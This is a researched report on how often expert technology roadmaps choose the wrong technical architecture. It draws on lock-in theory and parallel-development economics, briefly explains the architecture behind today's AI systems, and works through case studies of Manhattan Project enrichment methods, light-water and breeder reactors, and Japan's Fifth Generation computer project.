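# How often expert technology roadmaps pick the wrong technical architecture

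## What a technology roadmap commits to

A technology roadmap is a published plan in which an agency or industry body sets targets, dates and the technical approach it expects to use to meet them. This report is about how often the experts who write these plans choose the wrong approach. In 1991 the US Congress asked for a prototype automated highway, and the programme's showpiece was a line of cars that followed magnets in the road. Today's driverless taxis navigate with sensors in the car instead.

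Magnets in the road and sensors in the car are two architectures for the same job. An architecture is the basic design that determines how a system works. Engineers can improve a system for decades without changing its architecture, but when the architecture changes, much of the earlier equipment and training loses its value.

Kerr and Phaal, in *Technology roadmapping*, trace roadmaps to the early 1960s, when NASA engineers charted the order in which unmanned and then manned missions would go to Earth orbit, the Moon and the planets. Motorola popularized the method with a 1987 article on how the company matched its research to its product plans. In 2009, a bill in the US Congress, the Solar Technology Roadmap Act, directed the energy secretary to set out the country's research needs in solar power. The best-known roadmap is the chip industry's. The industry's US trade association gathered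 178 people for three days in 1992 to plan future generations of chips, and international editions of the roadmap followed until 2015.

*Fundamentals of Technology Roadmapping* (Garcia and Bray, 1997), a manual from the US government's Sandia laboratories, describes how a group writes a roadmap. The group starts from a need, which in the manual's example is a car that uses less fuel. It agrees on what the car must do and sets dated targets, such as 60 miles per gallon by 2000 and 80 by 2005. It lists the fields that could help, such as materials and engine controls, and works out what each would have to deliver. The group waits until this is done to compare rival technologies, estimate when each will mature, and recommend which to pursue.

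Planners therefore set the target and the date early and choose the architecture later, on different evidence. These are three separate claims, and any one can be wrong while the others are right. Engineers might reach 80 miles per gallon with the recommended materials, but not until 2012. They might reach it in 2005, but with an engine that none of the planners had listed. Or it might turn out that no car people will buy can reach 80 miles per gallon.

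A roadmap does not have to commit to one architecture. Garcia and Bray advise planners to choose a single path where the risk is low and to pursue several at once where it is high. A roadmap becomes a bet when money, a standard or a legal rule is tied to one architecture before anyone knows the result. The chip industry's roadmap went some way towards such a commitment. According to Garcia's *Introduction to technology roadmapping*, it included a common technology path for the whole industry's research, alongside the targets and the alternatives.

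### Four outcomes

In an invented example, the water ministry of a dry coastal country publishes a roadmap in 1990. The ministry commits to a target, which is to make fresh water from seawater for less than a dollar a cubic metre by 2000, and to a method, which is to boil the seawater and collect the steam. It funds only boiling plants. The plan can end in four ways.

| Outcome | What happens to the water plan |
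|---|---|
| Held | Boiling plants reach the price in 2000 or close to it |
| Late | Boiling plants reach the price, but in 2009 |
| Displaced | Plants that press seawater through a membrane reach the price, in whatever year |
| Abandoned | The ministry drops the goal, or no method has reached the price so far |

In both displaced and abandoned cases, the ministry is left with useless boiling plants, but the country gets cheap water only in the displaced cases. Abandoned is the least settled of the four labels. If someone reaches the target price in 2035, the case moves to late or displaced, so recent plans are harder to classify than old ones.

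Whether a roadmap is labelled wrong depends on how its goal is worded. Suppose the ministry had promised ten working boiling plants by 2000. Membranes could never displace that plan, because the promise itself specifies the architecture, and the ministry could report success even if its neighbours were getting cheaper water from membranes. For a related reason, Garcia and Bray insist that a roadmap should start from a need and not from a solution. Real plans often mix the two, so anyone who classifies them has to decide what the need was, and careful readers can disagree about that.

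### Lock-in

A plan can also count as held for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the choice. One is lock-in, in which an early choice wins because people adopted it first, whatever its merits. Arthur's (1989) *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* gave economists their standard model of lock-in. The model assumes increasing returns, meaning that each new adopter makes a technology more valuable to the next, because engineers learn from its use or users gain from compatible equipment.

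Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, reprint a table from Arthur's article that shows the effect. Two technologies compete, and the figures give the payoff to the next buyer after a given number of people have adopted each one. A selection of its columns is enough:

| Earlier adopters of the technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from technology A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 20 |
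| Payoff from technology B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 19 | 34 |

The first buyer chooses A because its payoff is 10 and B's is 4. Each purchase makes A slightly better, so every later buyer has even more reason to choose it. After a hundred purchases, A's payoff is 20. If the same hundred people had bought B, its payoff would be 34.

Changing course also becomes more expensive as more people buy A. Suppose a sponsor wants B to win and compensates each buyer for B's lower payoff until B can compete unaided. If the payoffs rise evenly between the columns, the sponsor has to compensate 20 buyers at the outset, at a total cost of 63 points. After a hundred people have bought A, the sponsor has to compensate 54 buyers, at a total cost of about 435 points.

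A is bound to win in that example. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) had already worked out a version in which chance decides the winner. Half the buyers prefer A, half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Suppose each buyer values their preferred technology at 10 and the other at 8, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds one point to its value. Once either technology is three adopters ahead, even buyers who prefer the other choose it, so its lead can only grow. An observer who knew every buyer's tastes could predict that one technology would take the whole market, but not which one.

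The typewriter keyboard is the textbook case. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, tells how the inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of an early machine so that its typebars would jam less often. Americans owned few more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, and rival designs soon removed the mechanical reason for the layout. Touch typing then settled the matter, because the method grew up on the Remington, a QWERTY machine. David identifies three conditions that produced the lock-in:

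- Technical interrelatedness: a typist's skill is useful only on a matching machine.
- Economies of scale: each additional QWERTY typist and machine made the layout cheaper to use for everyone else.
- Near-irreversible investment: a typist could not cheaply relearn, while a manufacturer could cheaply rearrange its keys, so the manufacturers came to the typists.

It is disputed whether typists ended up with the wrong keyboard. David relied on US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which typists who switched to a rival layout, the Dvorak keyboard, repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis found that the officer who supervised the Navy study was August Dvorak, the layout's co-inventor. They judged the study rigged and pointed to others that found little or no advantage. David had acknowledged that one story could not show how common such cases are. Their criticism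 makes the keyboard a weak example of an inferior design winning, but David's paper remains a good account of how a design becomes hard to replace.

Liebowitz and Margolis also attack the model. Whoever owns technology B has good reason to cut its price for early buyers. By the table's figures, that is a good investment, since 63 points of subsidy would leave the first hundred buyers 390 points better off in total, counting each payoff at the time of purchase. Buyers with some foresight would choose B without a subsidy if they expected a hundred others to join them. The trap also exists only if the technology that starts out worse improves faster. Sony's Beta home video format had a two-year head start and still lost to VHS, which offered longer recording times.

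These objections are strong where firms compete for customers but weaker for many government commitments. Liebowitz and Margolis are also less confident about choices outside markets, where often nobody owns the better alternative or can profit by moving people to it. For example, if a ministry funds only boiling plants, it has no rival with the money to subsidise membranes.

All this makes a successful choice hard to judge. Petrol engines beat steam engines in cars, but petrol may not have been the better technology. Arthur argues that petrol gained a small lead in North America between 1896 and 1898 and then received the production runs and engineering that steam never got. He cites a 1970 NASA study which concluded that engineers could design a steam system of about the same weight as an ordinary car engine, with fuel costs no higher. That does not prove steam would have won. But "held"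 means only that an architecture met its goal, so a count of displaced plans will miss mediocre architectures that met their goals and left their rivals without money.

A plan can be displaced even if it was a reasonable choice when it was made. Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish choices that people come to regret but could not have known to avoid from choices that were avoidable with the information available at the time. Only the avoidable ones count against the planners' judgement, but both kinds matter to anyone deciding how much to stake on a plan, because the money is lost either way.

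### Parallel development

Planners can also postpone the choice through parallel development, which means funding several rival architectures until the evidence favours one, then putting the large sums into that one. The water ministry would build one small boiling plant and one small membrane plant, run both for three years, and only then order the full-sized ones. It would pay for at least one pilot plant whose design it then rejects, but it could choose using measured costs instead of forecasts. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, modelled this trade-off mathematically for the US Air Force and found the strongest case for parallel work where the advance is large, the best option is very uncertain, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. Garcia and Bray add that planners should fix decision points at which they will declare a winner or drop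 a contender. Without them, a parallel programme can go on paying for every option.

Nelson worked at RAND, the research organisation that advised the Air Force, and his colleague Burton Klein had evidence of how badly early choices fared in weapons development. *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (Klein, 1962) reports on 24 weapon projects that began after the Second World War. Only three ended with the engine that the planners had first chosen, and nine went through three or more engines. Of six fighter planes studied more closely, four ended with different engines than planned and three with different electronics.

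Klein's explanation is based on what designers know at the start. Bridge builders mostly apply existing information, so they can usually keep a good initial design through construction. Fighter developers are still learning what their options can do. A guidance system they expected to weigh 300 pounds may weigh four times that, which forces changes elsewhere in the aircraft.

The figures support the claim that, at the edge of what engineers can build, specialists with good information often had to replace a major early choice. But three in 24 is not a base rate for roadmaps, meaning the share of comparable past cases that ended in a given way. An engine is a component, and a fighter with a different engine may still do its job. Klein's team was also studying ambitious military projects, and he wrote that the cost of gathering data had ruled out a proper statistical investigation.

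### Today's AI architecture and compute

The leading AI systems of 2026 share an architecture built around the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. A neural network is a large collection of adjustable numbers that turns an input into an output. A transformer works on text cut into short pieces and calculates, for each piece, how much weight to give the others around it.

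Developers first train the network to predict the next piece of text in a vast amount of writing, adjusting its numbers after each error. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as a proof or a computer program, a person or an automatic check scores each attempt, and adjustments make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Finally, they run the model as an agent, using ordinary software that connects it to tools such as a web browser or a command line, returns the results to it, and repeats the cycle until the task is finished. "Today's AI architecture" means this whole package, so a successor could replace one part and keep the rest.

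Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second will perform about 8.6 × 10^25 over 100 days. Developers can estimate that total before training begins, so it appeals to anyone who wants a simple measure of how powerful a model will be. But the same compute produces different abilities under different architectures, so the effect of a legal limit written in FLOP depends on the architecture, even if the law never mentions one.

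## Atomic programmes, 1942–1983

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build an atomic bomb, is the best-known case of parallel development. Its engineers built full-sized plants for several rival methods because they could not tell which would work, and they eventually needed nearly all of them.

### Enriching uranium

An atomic bomb depends on a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits an atom, releasing more neutrons that split further atoms. Uranium-235 can sustain this, but it makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical and about 1% heavier. To enrich uranium, meaning to raise the share of uranium-235, engineers had to exploit that small difference in weight. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history, describes four ways to do it.

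- Gaseous diffusion: pumps push a uranium gas through a barrier with millions of tiny holes per square inch. The lighter molecules move slightly faster, so slightly more of them get through. Even a perfect barrier would raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by only 0.43% per pass, so it would take more than 1,600 passes to turn natural uranium into 90% uranium-235.
- Electromagnetic separation: a machine gives uranium atoms an electric charge and fires them through a magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter atoms more, so the two kinds land in separate collectors. Each pass enriches the uranium a great deal, but the quantities are tiny. One laboratory machine of 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to separate a gram.
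- Thermal diffusion: a liquid uranium compound fills the gap between a hot vertical pipe and a cooler one around it. The lighter molecules gather near the hot wall and rise, so the liquid at the top is slightly enriched.
- The centrifuge: a cylinder spins the gas at high speed, which presses the heavier molecules towards the wall. Operators draw off enriched gas near the centre.

Expert opinion on the best method changed repeatedly, as Gosling's account shows.

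| Date | Who judged | Favoured method |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | Many American scientists | Centrifuge |
| July 1941 | The MAUD Committee, a British government panel | Gaseous diffusion |
| Autumn 1942 | The project's scientific executive committee | Electromagnetic separation |
| Late 1942 | A review panel under Warren Lewis, a chemical engineer | Gaseous diffusion |
| Mid-1944 | British experts | Electromagnetic separation |

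In May 1942 the scientists in charge found no front-runner and recommended pursuing four routes at once. Three were enrichment methods: gaseous diffusion, the centrifuge and electromagnetic separation. The fourth was a reactor that would make plutonium, an alternative bomb material. At one point that year the executive committee considered relying on electromagnetic separation alone, but one of its members, James Conant, talked the others out of it. In November the project's military committee cancelled the centrifuge because vibration kept breaking the parts of a model that Westinghouse had built, though the Nuclear Museum dates the end of Army support to January 1944. The military committee moved the other three routes to full scale without pilot plants.

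This was an expensive form of parallel development. Nelson's case for the approach is strongest when prototypes are cheap, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, held that time was worth more than money and paid for full-scale plants. Engineers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, built a $500 million gaseous diffusion plant before anyone could make a usable barrier for it. The first unit of the electromagnetic plant leaked and short-circuited so badly that Groves shut it down in December 1943.

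Thermal diffusion, which the planners had left out, ended up helping. A government committee had rejected it in 1940, but the physicist Philip Abelson had kept working on it for the Navy. In spring 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, told Groves about Abelson's work. Groves gave a contractor ninety days to build a plant with 2,142 columns, compared with 100 in Abelson's. According to the National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium*, uranium then passed from thermal diffusion to gaseous diffusion to the electromagnetic plant, and each stage raised the concentration. If the planners had funded all the methods only to pick a winner, they would have closed two plants that the third one needed.

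The atomic bomb project kept close to its schedule. In December 1942, Vannevar Bush, who directed government science during the war, told President Roosevelt that bombs were possible in the first half of 1945. The first test took place on 16 July 1945.

Cancelling the centrifuge was a sound decision for a bomb due in 1945, but a poor basis for choosing enrichment technology in the following decades. In the 1950s engineers in the Soviet Union, among them the captured Austrian physicist Gernot Zippe, built a light rotor that spun on a needle-like bearing and largely overcame the mechanical problems. Centrifuges use about a fiftieth as much electricity as gaseous diffusion, and they now do almost all the world's enrichment. The United States kept its last gaseous diffusion plant running until 2013.

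### The plutonium gun

Designers at Los Alamos planned to detonate uranium and plutonium the same way. A gun would fire one piece of the material into another, forming a mass large enough to sustain a chain reaction. The pieces had to meet before a stray neutron started the reaction, because an early start would destroy them with little explosive effect. Plutonium emits more stray neutrons than uranium, so its gun had to fire faster, at about 3,000 feet a second.

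Plutonium-240 ruled out even a fast gun. A reactor turns uranium-238 into plutonium-239, the useful form, but some of those atoms absorb another neutron and become plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously and releases neutrons. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned about this. The first plutonium samples came from particle accelerators and contained very little plutonium-240, but in 1944 scientists measured plutonium from the Oak Ridge reactor and found that Seaborg was right. Los Alamos gave up the plutonium gun on 17 July that year.

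The alternative was implosion, in which explosives surrounding a ball of plutonium go off together and squeeze it until it is dense enough to sustain a chain reaction. This happens much faster than a gun can bring two pieces together. Seth Neddermeyer, a physicist at Los Alamos, had been testing the idea with little support, because the head of weapons engineering preferred the familiar artillery method. Late in 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann argued that a faster, more powerful squeeze would also need less plutonium. Oppenheimer then put an explosives expert, George Kistiakowsky, in charge of perfecting implosion.

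When the plutonium gun failed, the laboratory already had a team, test results and a prototype casing for implosion. Implosion still seemed unlikely to work in the summer of 1944, but Oppenheimer reorganised the whole laboratory around it. The laboratory tested an implosion bomb in July 1945, one day short of a year after giving up the gun. The plutonium gun counts as displaced, although the programme as a whole held.

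In late 1942 engineers at DuPont, the company that was to build the plutonium reactors, ranked four ways of cooling them and put helium first and ordinary water last. By the end of February 1943 they had switched to water, because Enrico Fermi's measurements had shown that the chain reaction had more neutrons to spare than expected, and because they doubted that the helium compressors would be ready in time.

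### The light-water reactor

Ordinary water, which engineers call light water, also became the standard coolant for nuclear power stations. In a light-water reactor, it carries heat away from the fuel and slows the neutrons, which makes them much more likely to split uranium-235. Water slows neutrons over a short distance, so the core can be small. But it also absorbs some of them, so the fuel has to be slightly enriched. Graphite and heavy water (water made with a heavier form of hydrogen) absorb fewer neutrons, so reactors that use them can run on natural uranium.

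Under Hyman Rickover, the US Navy developed a light-water reactor for the submarine Nautilus, which first sailed on nuclear power in January 1955. The reactor's small core suited a submarine, and the United States already had enrichment plants from the war to supply its fuel. The Navy also gave a second submarine, Seawolf, a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, but replaced it with a water-cooled one after leaks.

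The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran American nuclear research, wanted a civilian power station quickly, and the Navy's design was the furthest along. Rickover's group and Westinghouse adapted a reactor they had been designing for an aircraft carrier, and the resulting plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, opened in 1957. According to the Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017), the AEC accounted for about a fifth of federal research spending just after the war, and power reactors took about 40% of the AEC's research budget. In the mid-1960s General Electric and Westinghouse won over the electricity companies by selling complete light-water plants at fixed prices, often at a loss.

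In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan regards this history as a case of lock-in. He starts from the view that light water is inferior to other reactor types. He attributes its dominance largely to the Navy, which adopted it early and developed it heavily, so that it was entrenched by the time rival designs were ready for the civilian market.

There is a good case that light water was also the better design. Graphite-and-gas reactors of the 1960s needed cores dozens of times larger to produce the same heat. They therefore needed more steel and concrete, and experience would not have changed that. Rival designs also had government funding, with Britain, France and Canada all backing reactors that ran on natural uranium. France had its own working graphite reactors but still switched to light water in 1969 because of cost. The Soviet Union, which bought nothing from Westinghouse,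 also ended up building mostly water-cooled reactors similar to the American ones.

Each of these facts can also be interpreted differently. By 1969 light water was cheap partly because American firms had already built so much of it, and the Soviet Union had also developed water-cooled reactors for submarines. Canada's heavy-water reactors ran very reliably despite a much smaller programme. Compactness also has a drawback on land, where there is plenty of room, because a small, powerful core overheats quickly if it loses its cooling water. Settling the argument would require knowing what a heavy-water or gas-cooled reactor would cost after as much development as light water received, and neither type has had that much.

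This report counts light water as a choice that lasted, whether or not it was the best one, because more than four-fifths of the world's power reactors now use it.

### The Clinch River breeder reactor

In the early 1970s, American planners expected electricity companies to order so many light-water reactors that cheap uranium would run short. They proposed to meet the shortage with breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they use.

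When a fast neutron splits a plutonium atom, the atom releases about three neutrons. One has to split another plutonium atom to keep the reaction going. A second can turn an atom of uranium-238 into plutonium, which replaces the atom just used. Some of the rest are lost, but if uranium-238 absorbs enough neutrons, the reactor ends up with more plutonium than it started with. It can therefore use the 99% of natural uranium that light-water reactors mostly leave unused.

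Breeding works well only if the neutrons stay fast, which rules out water as a coolant. Designers chose liquid sodium, which burns in air and reacts violently with water. Cochran, Feiveson and von Hippel report in *Fast Reactor Development in the United States* that work on these fast reactors took up a large part of American civilian nuclear research until the early 1980s.

In 1971 President Nixon called the fast breeder the country's best hope for economical clean energy and promised a working demonstration by 1980, a 350-megawatt plant to be built on the Clinch River in Tennessee. By the mid-1970s federal planners expected the first large commercial breeder in 1987 and 186 of them by 2000. Ramana, Schneider and von Hippel write in *The History and Status of Fast Breeder Reactor Programs* that breeder programmes in six countries relied on the assumptions that uranium would become scarce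 and expensive and that breeders would quickly become competitive.

For a while the uranium market seemed to support this. Prices rose in the mid-1970s, but the Heritage Foundation's 1982 critique, *The Clinch River Folly*, calls the rise misleading. Electricity companies had expected demand to keep growing at its old pace. When growth slowed, they cancelled reactor orders, and the uranium shortage never came. By 1981 uranium cost about $25 a pound, and analysts estimated that it would have to reach nearly $165 before a breeder could compete. Other analysts, using mostly the AEC's own publications, had calculated that existing reactor types could meet even the highest forecasts until 2020 with known American uranium costing no more than $50 a pound.

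The critics' forecasts were uncertain too. In 1979 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that nobody could say with confidence when the country would need breeders. A year later, on similar grounds, it criticised the Carter administration's policy against breeders, and pointed out that losing oil from the Persian Gulf could revive the need for nuclear power. That uncertainty was a reason to continue research, but a weak reason to build a plant whose value depended on when breeders would be needed.

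Meanwhile the estimated cost of the plant kept rising.

| Date of estimate | Total cost |
|---|---|
| 1971 | About $400 million |
| 1972 | About $700 million |
| End of 1980 | $3.2 billion |
| December 1982 | $3.6 billion |
| September 1983 | $4.2 billion |

General prices rose about two and a half times between 1971 and 1983, so the real cost roughly quadrupled. The figure for 1980 comes from a GAO report of May 1981. GAO's *Analysis of the Department of Energy's Clinch River Breeder Reactor Cost Estimate* (1982) accepted the department's figures for building the plant but found that they left out the plutonium needed to fuel it. By the time of GAO's *Private Financing for the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1983), the project had spent $1.66 billion and needed another $2.5 billion. Industry had promised $257 million, which would have covered most of the 1971 estimate but only about 6% of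 the 1983 total.

President Carter tried to stop the project from 1977, arguing that it was expensive and technically obsolete and that its plutonium could help other countries build bombs. Congress kept it alive, and President Reagan revived it in 1981. On 26 October 1983 the Senate voted 56 to 40 against further funding.

Clinch River, which the economists Linda Cohen and Roger Noll later included in their assessment of federal technology programmes, counts as abandoned. Its goal was a commercially competitive breeder, and no reactor of any design has met that goal. If the goal is defined as affordable fuel for nuclear power, the case could be called displaced, since light-water reactors running on cheap uranium met it. As of 2026 there are still only a handful of fast reactors, most of them state-backed. They include two power reactors in Russia and an Indian test reactor that now supplies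 heat to a pilot hydrogen plant, according to The Week's *India advances clean energy push with world's first nuclear-powered hydrogen production facility* (2026).

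## Japan's Fifth Generation computers, 1982–1992

In October 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented a ten-year plan for a new kind of computer, which it called the fifth generation. The first four generations had differed mainly in their parts, from vacuum tubes to chips with ever more circuits. The fifth would also work differently, by reasoning from stored knowledge.

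MITI and Japanese companies set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in 1982 to run the project. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* states its central belief that "logical inference using knowledgebases" would be the "kernel function" of future knowledge processing. Logical inference means drawing conclusions from facts and rules, and a knowledge base stores those facts and rules. Ordinary computers mostly do arithmetic and move data, so programmers have to break every problem into those steps. ICOT expected inference to become the basic operation instead, and wanted hardware that would do it directly.

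The planners chose this design after long deliberation. Kahaner (1993), in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, reproduces an account by Koichi Furukawa, a deputy director of ICOT's research centre. According to Furukawa, about a hundred committee members held well over a hundred meetings between 1979 and 1981. They considered inference computers, supercomputers for science, better workstations, large databases and networks of specialised machines. They settled on a design in which a logic language would connect the hardware to the software, so that every program would ultimately run as inference.

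National pride also played a part. Hewitt (2009) writes in *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* that MITI wanted to show that Japan could invent computer technology and not just copy the Americans. Most developers of logic programming worked outside the United States, which made the field a good place to try to overtake IBM. Hewitt had a rival approach to programming, so he was not a neutral observer, but the project's supporters described its aims similarly.

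### How logic programming works

In most programming languages, a program is a list of instructions. In logic programming, it is a list of facts and rules, and the computer works out the steps. A small family tree takes three lines in Prolog, the logic language that ICOT started with:

```
parent(hana, ken).
parent(ken, yumi).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The first two lines mean that Hana is a parent of Ken and Ken is a parent of Yumi. The third is a rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some person Y and Y is a parent of Z. If a user asks who Hana's grandchildren are, the computer finds the answer in three steps.

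1. It matches the question to the rule, with Hana as X. It now needs a child of Hana, and then a child of that child.
2. It matches "Hana is a parent of Y" to the first line, so Y is Ken.
3. It matches "Ken is a parent of Z" to the second line, so Z is Yumi.

Each match is one logical inference, and engineers measured the speed of these systems in logical inferences per second (LIPS). A machine running at 100,000 LIPS could answer about 33,000 such questions a second. A user can also find Yumi's grandparents with the same three lines, because the rule does not specify which name the user already knows.

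The rule does not specify an order of work either, and ICOT saw this as the way to speed up inference. Foster and Gregory (1987), in *Parallel LP Languages*, explain that people can read a logic rule as a statement, as a procedure, or as a network of processes running at the same time. Suppose Hana has twenty children. Twenty processors could each look for the children of one of them. Or one processor could look for Hana's children and pass on each name as it finds it, while a second looks up that person's children. ICOT hoped that enough processors would make inference a thousand times faster.

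### From Prolog to KL1

When Prolog has several possible matches, it tries one and, if that leads nowhere, goes back and tries another. This search is hard to spread across many processors. The French computer scientist Gilles Kahn pointed out in *FGCS Assessment* that a processor may discover at any moment that the work it has handed to others is useless and should stop. Prolog also had no way to describe processes that run side by side and exchange messages, which the operating system of a parallel computer needs.

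In 1983 three foreign researchers, Keith Clark, Steve Gregory and Ehud Shapiro, visited ICOT and argued for a different type of logic language. Clark writes in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* (1992) that he believes they helped persuade Furukawa and his colleagues. Kazunori Ueda then designed a simpler language of this type, which became the core of Kernel Language 1 (KL1).

In KL1, each rule has a test. When several rules could apply, the computer checks their tests at the same time, commits to one rule that passes, and permanently discards the others, so it never has to go back and cancel work. But a program that commits to one of Hana's children will never find the grandchildren born to the others unless the programmer writes out the search by hand. The name "kernel" suggested that the designers hoped to restore Prolog's search later, according to *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022),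 but KL1 kept its basic form until the project ended.

This change removed much of the original appeal of logic programming. In *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, David Warren complained that KL1 programmers had to work out for themselves how to divide a task among processors, which he had hoped the system would do automatically. He considered KL1 too low-level for most users and too high-level for the bottom layer of the software. Clark replied to such criticism that, in 1983, no other logic language that could run efficiently on parallel hardware could support an operating system, but he agreed that by 1992 there were better starting points, including one from Warren's own group.

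### The inference machines

ICOT first built sequential machines, called PSI, which made one inference at a time and served as workstations for the project's own researchers. PSI ran an extended version of Prolog, and ICOT wrote the whole operating system in that language. The first model's processor filled more than ten circuit boards, while the second model's needed only three.

The parallel inference machines (PIM) were the main product. ICOT built five versions to run KL1, each with clusters of processors joined by a network. Their operating system, PIMOS, was written almost entirely in KL1 and had about 133,000 lines of code. Researchers used the machines to design circuits, compare biological data, analyse Japanese sentences, reason about legal cases and prove theorems.

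The plan called for a prototype with a thousand processors that would reach between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second (LIPS). Akarinohon's *Fifth Generation Computer* gives about 100,000 LIPS for a typical workstation of the time, and Warren gives only 40,000 for the best Prolog systems. By 1992 the parallel machines had reached 150 million, according to Feigenbaum and Shrobe's *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (1993). That is at least 1,500 times the starting speed and above the lower end of the target. The speeds are not strictly comparable, because an inference in KL1 does less than one in Prolog. Warren allowed for this and still called the result remarkable, since large parallel computers had hardly existed when the project began.

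MITI paid for the research in stages, which Kahaner's summary lists in round figures.

| Fiscal years | Purpose | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1982–84 | Basic technologies | ¥8 billion |
| 1985–88 | Small and medium subsystems | ¥22 billion |
| 1989–91 | Complete prototype | ¥21 billion |
| 1992 | Evaluation and improvement | ¥3.6 billion |

Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, gives the total as ¥54.15 billion ($416.54 million) and the staff as around 100 young engineers. Michard (1992) reports that ICOT began with about 40 researchers and grew to about 200, including some foreign visitors. Most came from the computer manufacturers on three-year assignments, so few stayed long enough to work on a machine from design to use.

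### What displaced the design

Ordinary microprocessors overtook the project's sequential machines before it finished. During the 1980s, chip makers turned to RISC designs, which use a small set of simple instructions and run them very quickly. Compilers, which translate a programmer's code into a chip's instructions, also improved. The latest Prolog compilers analysed a program in advance and produced efficient RISC code. Clark wrote that the compiled programs ran on $5,000 workstations about as fast as Prolog ran on PSI, and that those workstations also offered the standard Unix software that many people relied on. Earlier American computers built specially for the language Lisp had failed for the same reason.

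It was less clear whether ordinary hardware could also match the parallel machines. Warren thought commercial computers with many processors might come close if someone moved ICOT's software onto them, but nobody had tested this by June 1992. Rick Stevens (1992), in *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project*, asked whether special-purpose hardware gave knowledge-based systems any advantage over general-purpose machines, and answered "NO".

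The underlying difficulty was that a specialised machine takes years to design and sells in small numbers, while makers of general-purpose chips sell far more and can bring out faster ones in the meantime. Even Wolfgang Bibel, who expected machines dedicated to logic to win in the end, accepted in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992) that general-purpose computers might then be improving too fast for specialisation to be worthwhile. ICOT drew a similar conclusion from its experience, and in a two-year follow-on project from 1993 it set out to move KL1 and PIMOS to standard Unix machines, because outsiders could not run its larger programs without ICOT hardware.

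The belief that future computers would run on logical inference lasted longer, until learning from data displaced that approach. Kahn wrote in 1992 that AI was limited by people's ability to describe problems well enough for a computer to solve them, not by hardware or software. A family tree takes three lines to describe, but nobody has managed to write down all the facts and rules that a person uses to hold a conversation. Training a neural network on examples avoids much of that work.

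Today's AI runs on thousands of specialised processors working in parallel, as ICOT expected, but those processors mostly multiply and add large tables of numbers. Warren had praised ICOT's applications because they showed that parallel computers could do something other than repetitive arithmetic. Logic programming has continued on a smaller scale. Shapiro, one of the 1983 visitors, presents a new parallel logic language for AI in *GLP* (2026).

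### The 1992 evaluations

On 3 June 1992 ICOT held a closed workshop in Tokyo to evaluate the project. ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992) lists 21 overseas guests, ten of whom gave ten-minute presentations. ICOT's research director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, chaired the meeting. The speakers were mostly researchers who had worked with ICOT, and many had built their careers on logic programming. Clark acknowledged that he owed his professorship partly to the interest the project had created. Speaker after speaker urged the two MITI officials present to keep ICOT open, and Shapiro (1992) jokingly described the event as "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against them.

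Clark wrote that the project had had more impact than any other in computer science, and Bibel called it an "outstanding success". This praise carries limited weight. The criticisms are more informative, because the people who made them had every reason to play them down. According to Shapiro, most speakers thought the hardware would matter less in the long run than the software, and some called the heavy spending on hardware a mistake.

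They also found little proof that logic programming was better than the alternatives. Shapiro concluded that ICOT's applications showed that the approach was practical but not that it was superior, partly because ICOT had developed them in an artificial setting without real users. Alain Michard, in *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, thought that other researchers had produced similar demonstrations on conventional computers. The theorem provers made a stronger impression. Ross Overbeek, in *A Report on My Visit to FGCS'92*, had expected little from them, but noted that one had proved a previously open theorem.

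Hervé Gallaire, who had run a similar European laboratory, wrote in *Report on FGCS Project* that he had never believed ICOT could carry out much of its grand plan, but had expected to see someone using the technology by 1992. The manufacturers had supplied the staff and built the machines, but they did not seem to be adopting the results. Feigenbaum and Shrobe attribute the manufacturers' disenchantment to the lack of useful applications and the choice of a programming language outside the mainstream.

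Warren blamed how MITI had organised the work. He argued that nobody can fix ten years of basic research in advance, with set phases, milestones and hardware to deliver, and that this plan had kept ICOT from reconsidering its direction. The plan was not completely rigid, since ICOT replaced its main language early on, but ICOT kept building special hardware until the end. It developed five alternative parallel machines, though all five relied on the same basic idea. A sixth team running KL1 on commercial processors could have shown whether the special hardware was worth the money.

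Evan Tick, who had worked at ICOT, thought its most important product was people (*ICOT Evaluation Report*, 1992). Engineers from competing companies had worked together, published their research and earned doctorates in unusual numbers, and several had become professors.

### Failure or success

The *New York Times* reported on 5 June 1992 that the project was "fizzling to a close" (reprinted in Watkins, *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*). It said the project had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that the computer industry wanted. In the newspaper's view, MITI's choice had seemed wise in 1982, but the industry had since moved in another direction. Fuchi told the paper that critics who had once found the project reckless were now complaining that it had failed to achieve such grand goals.

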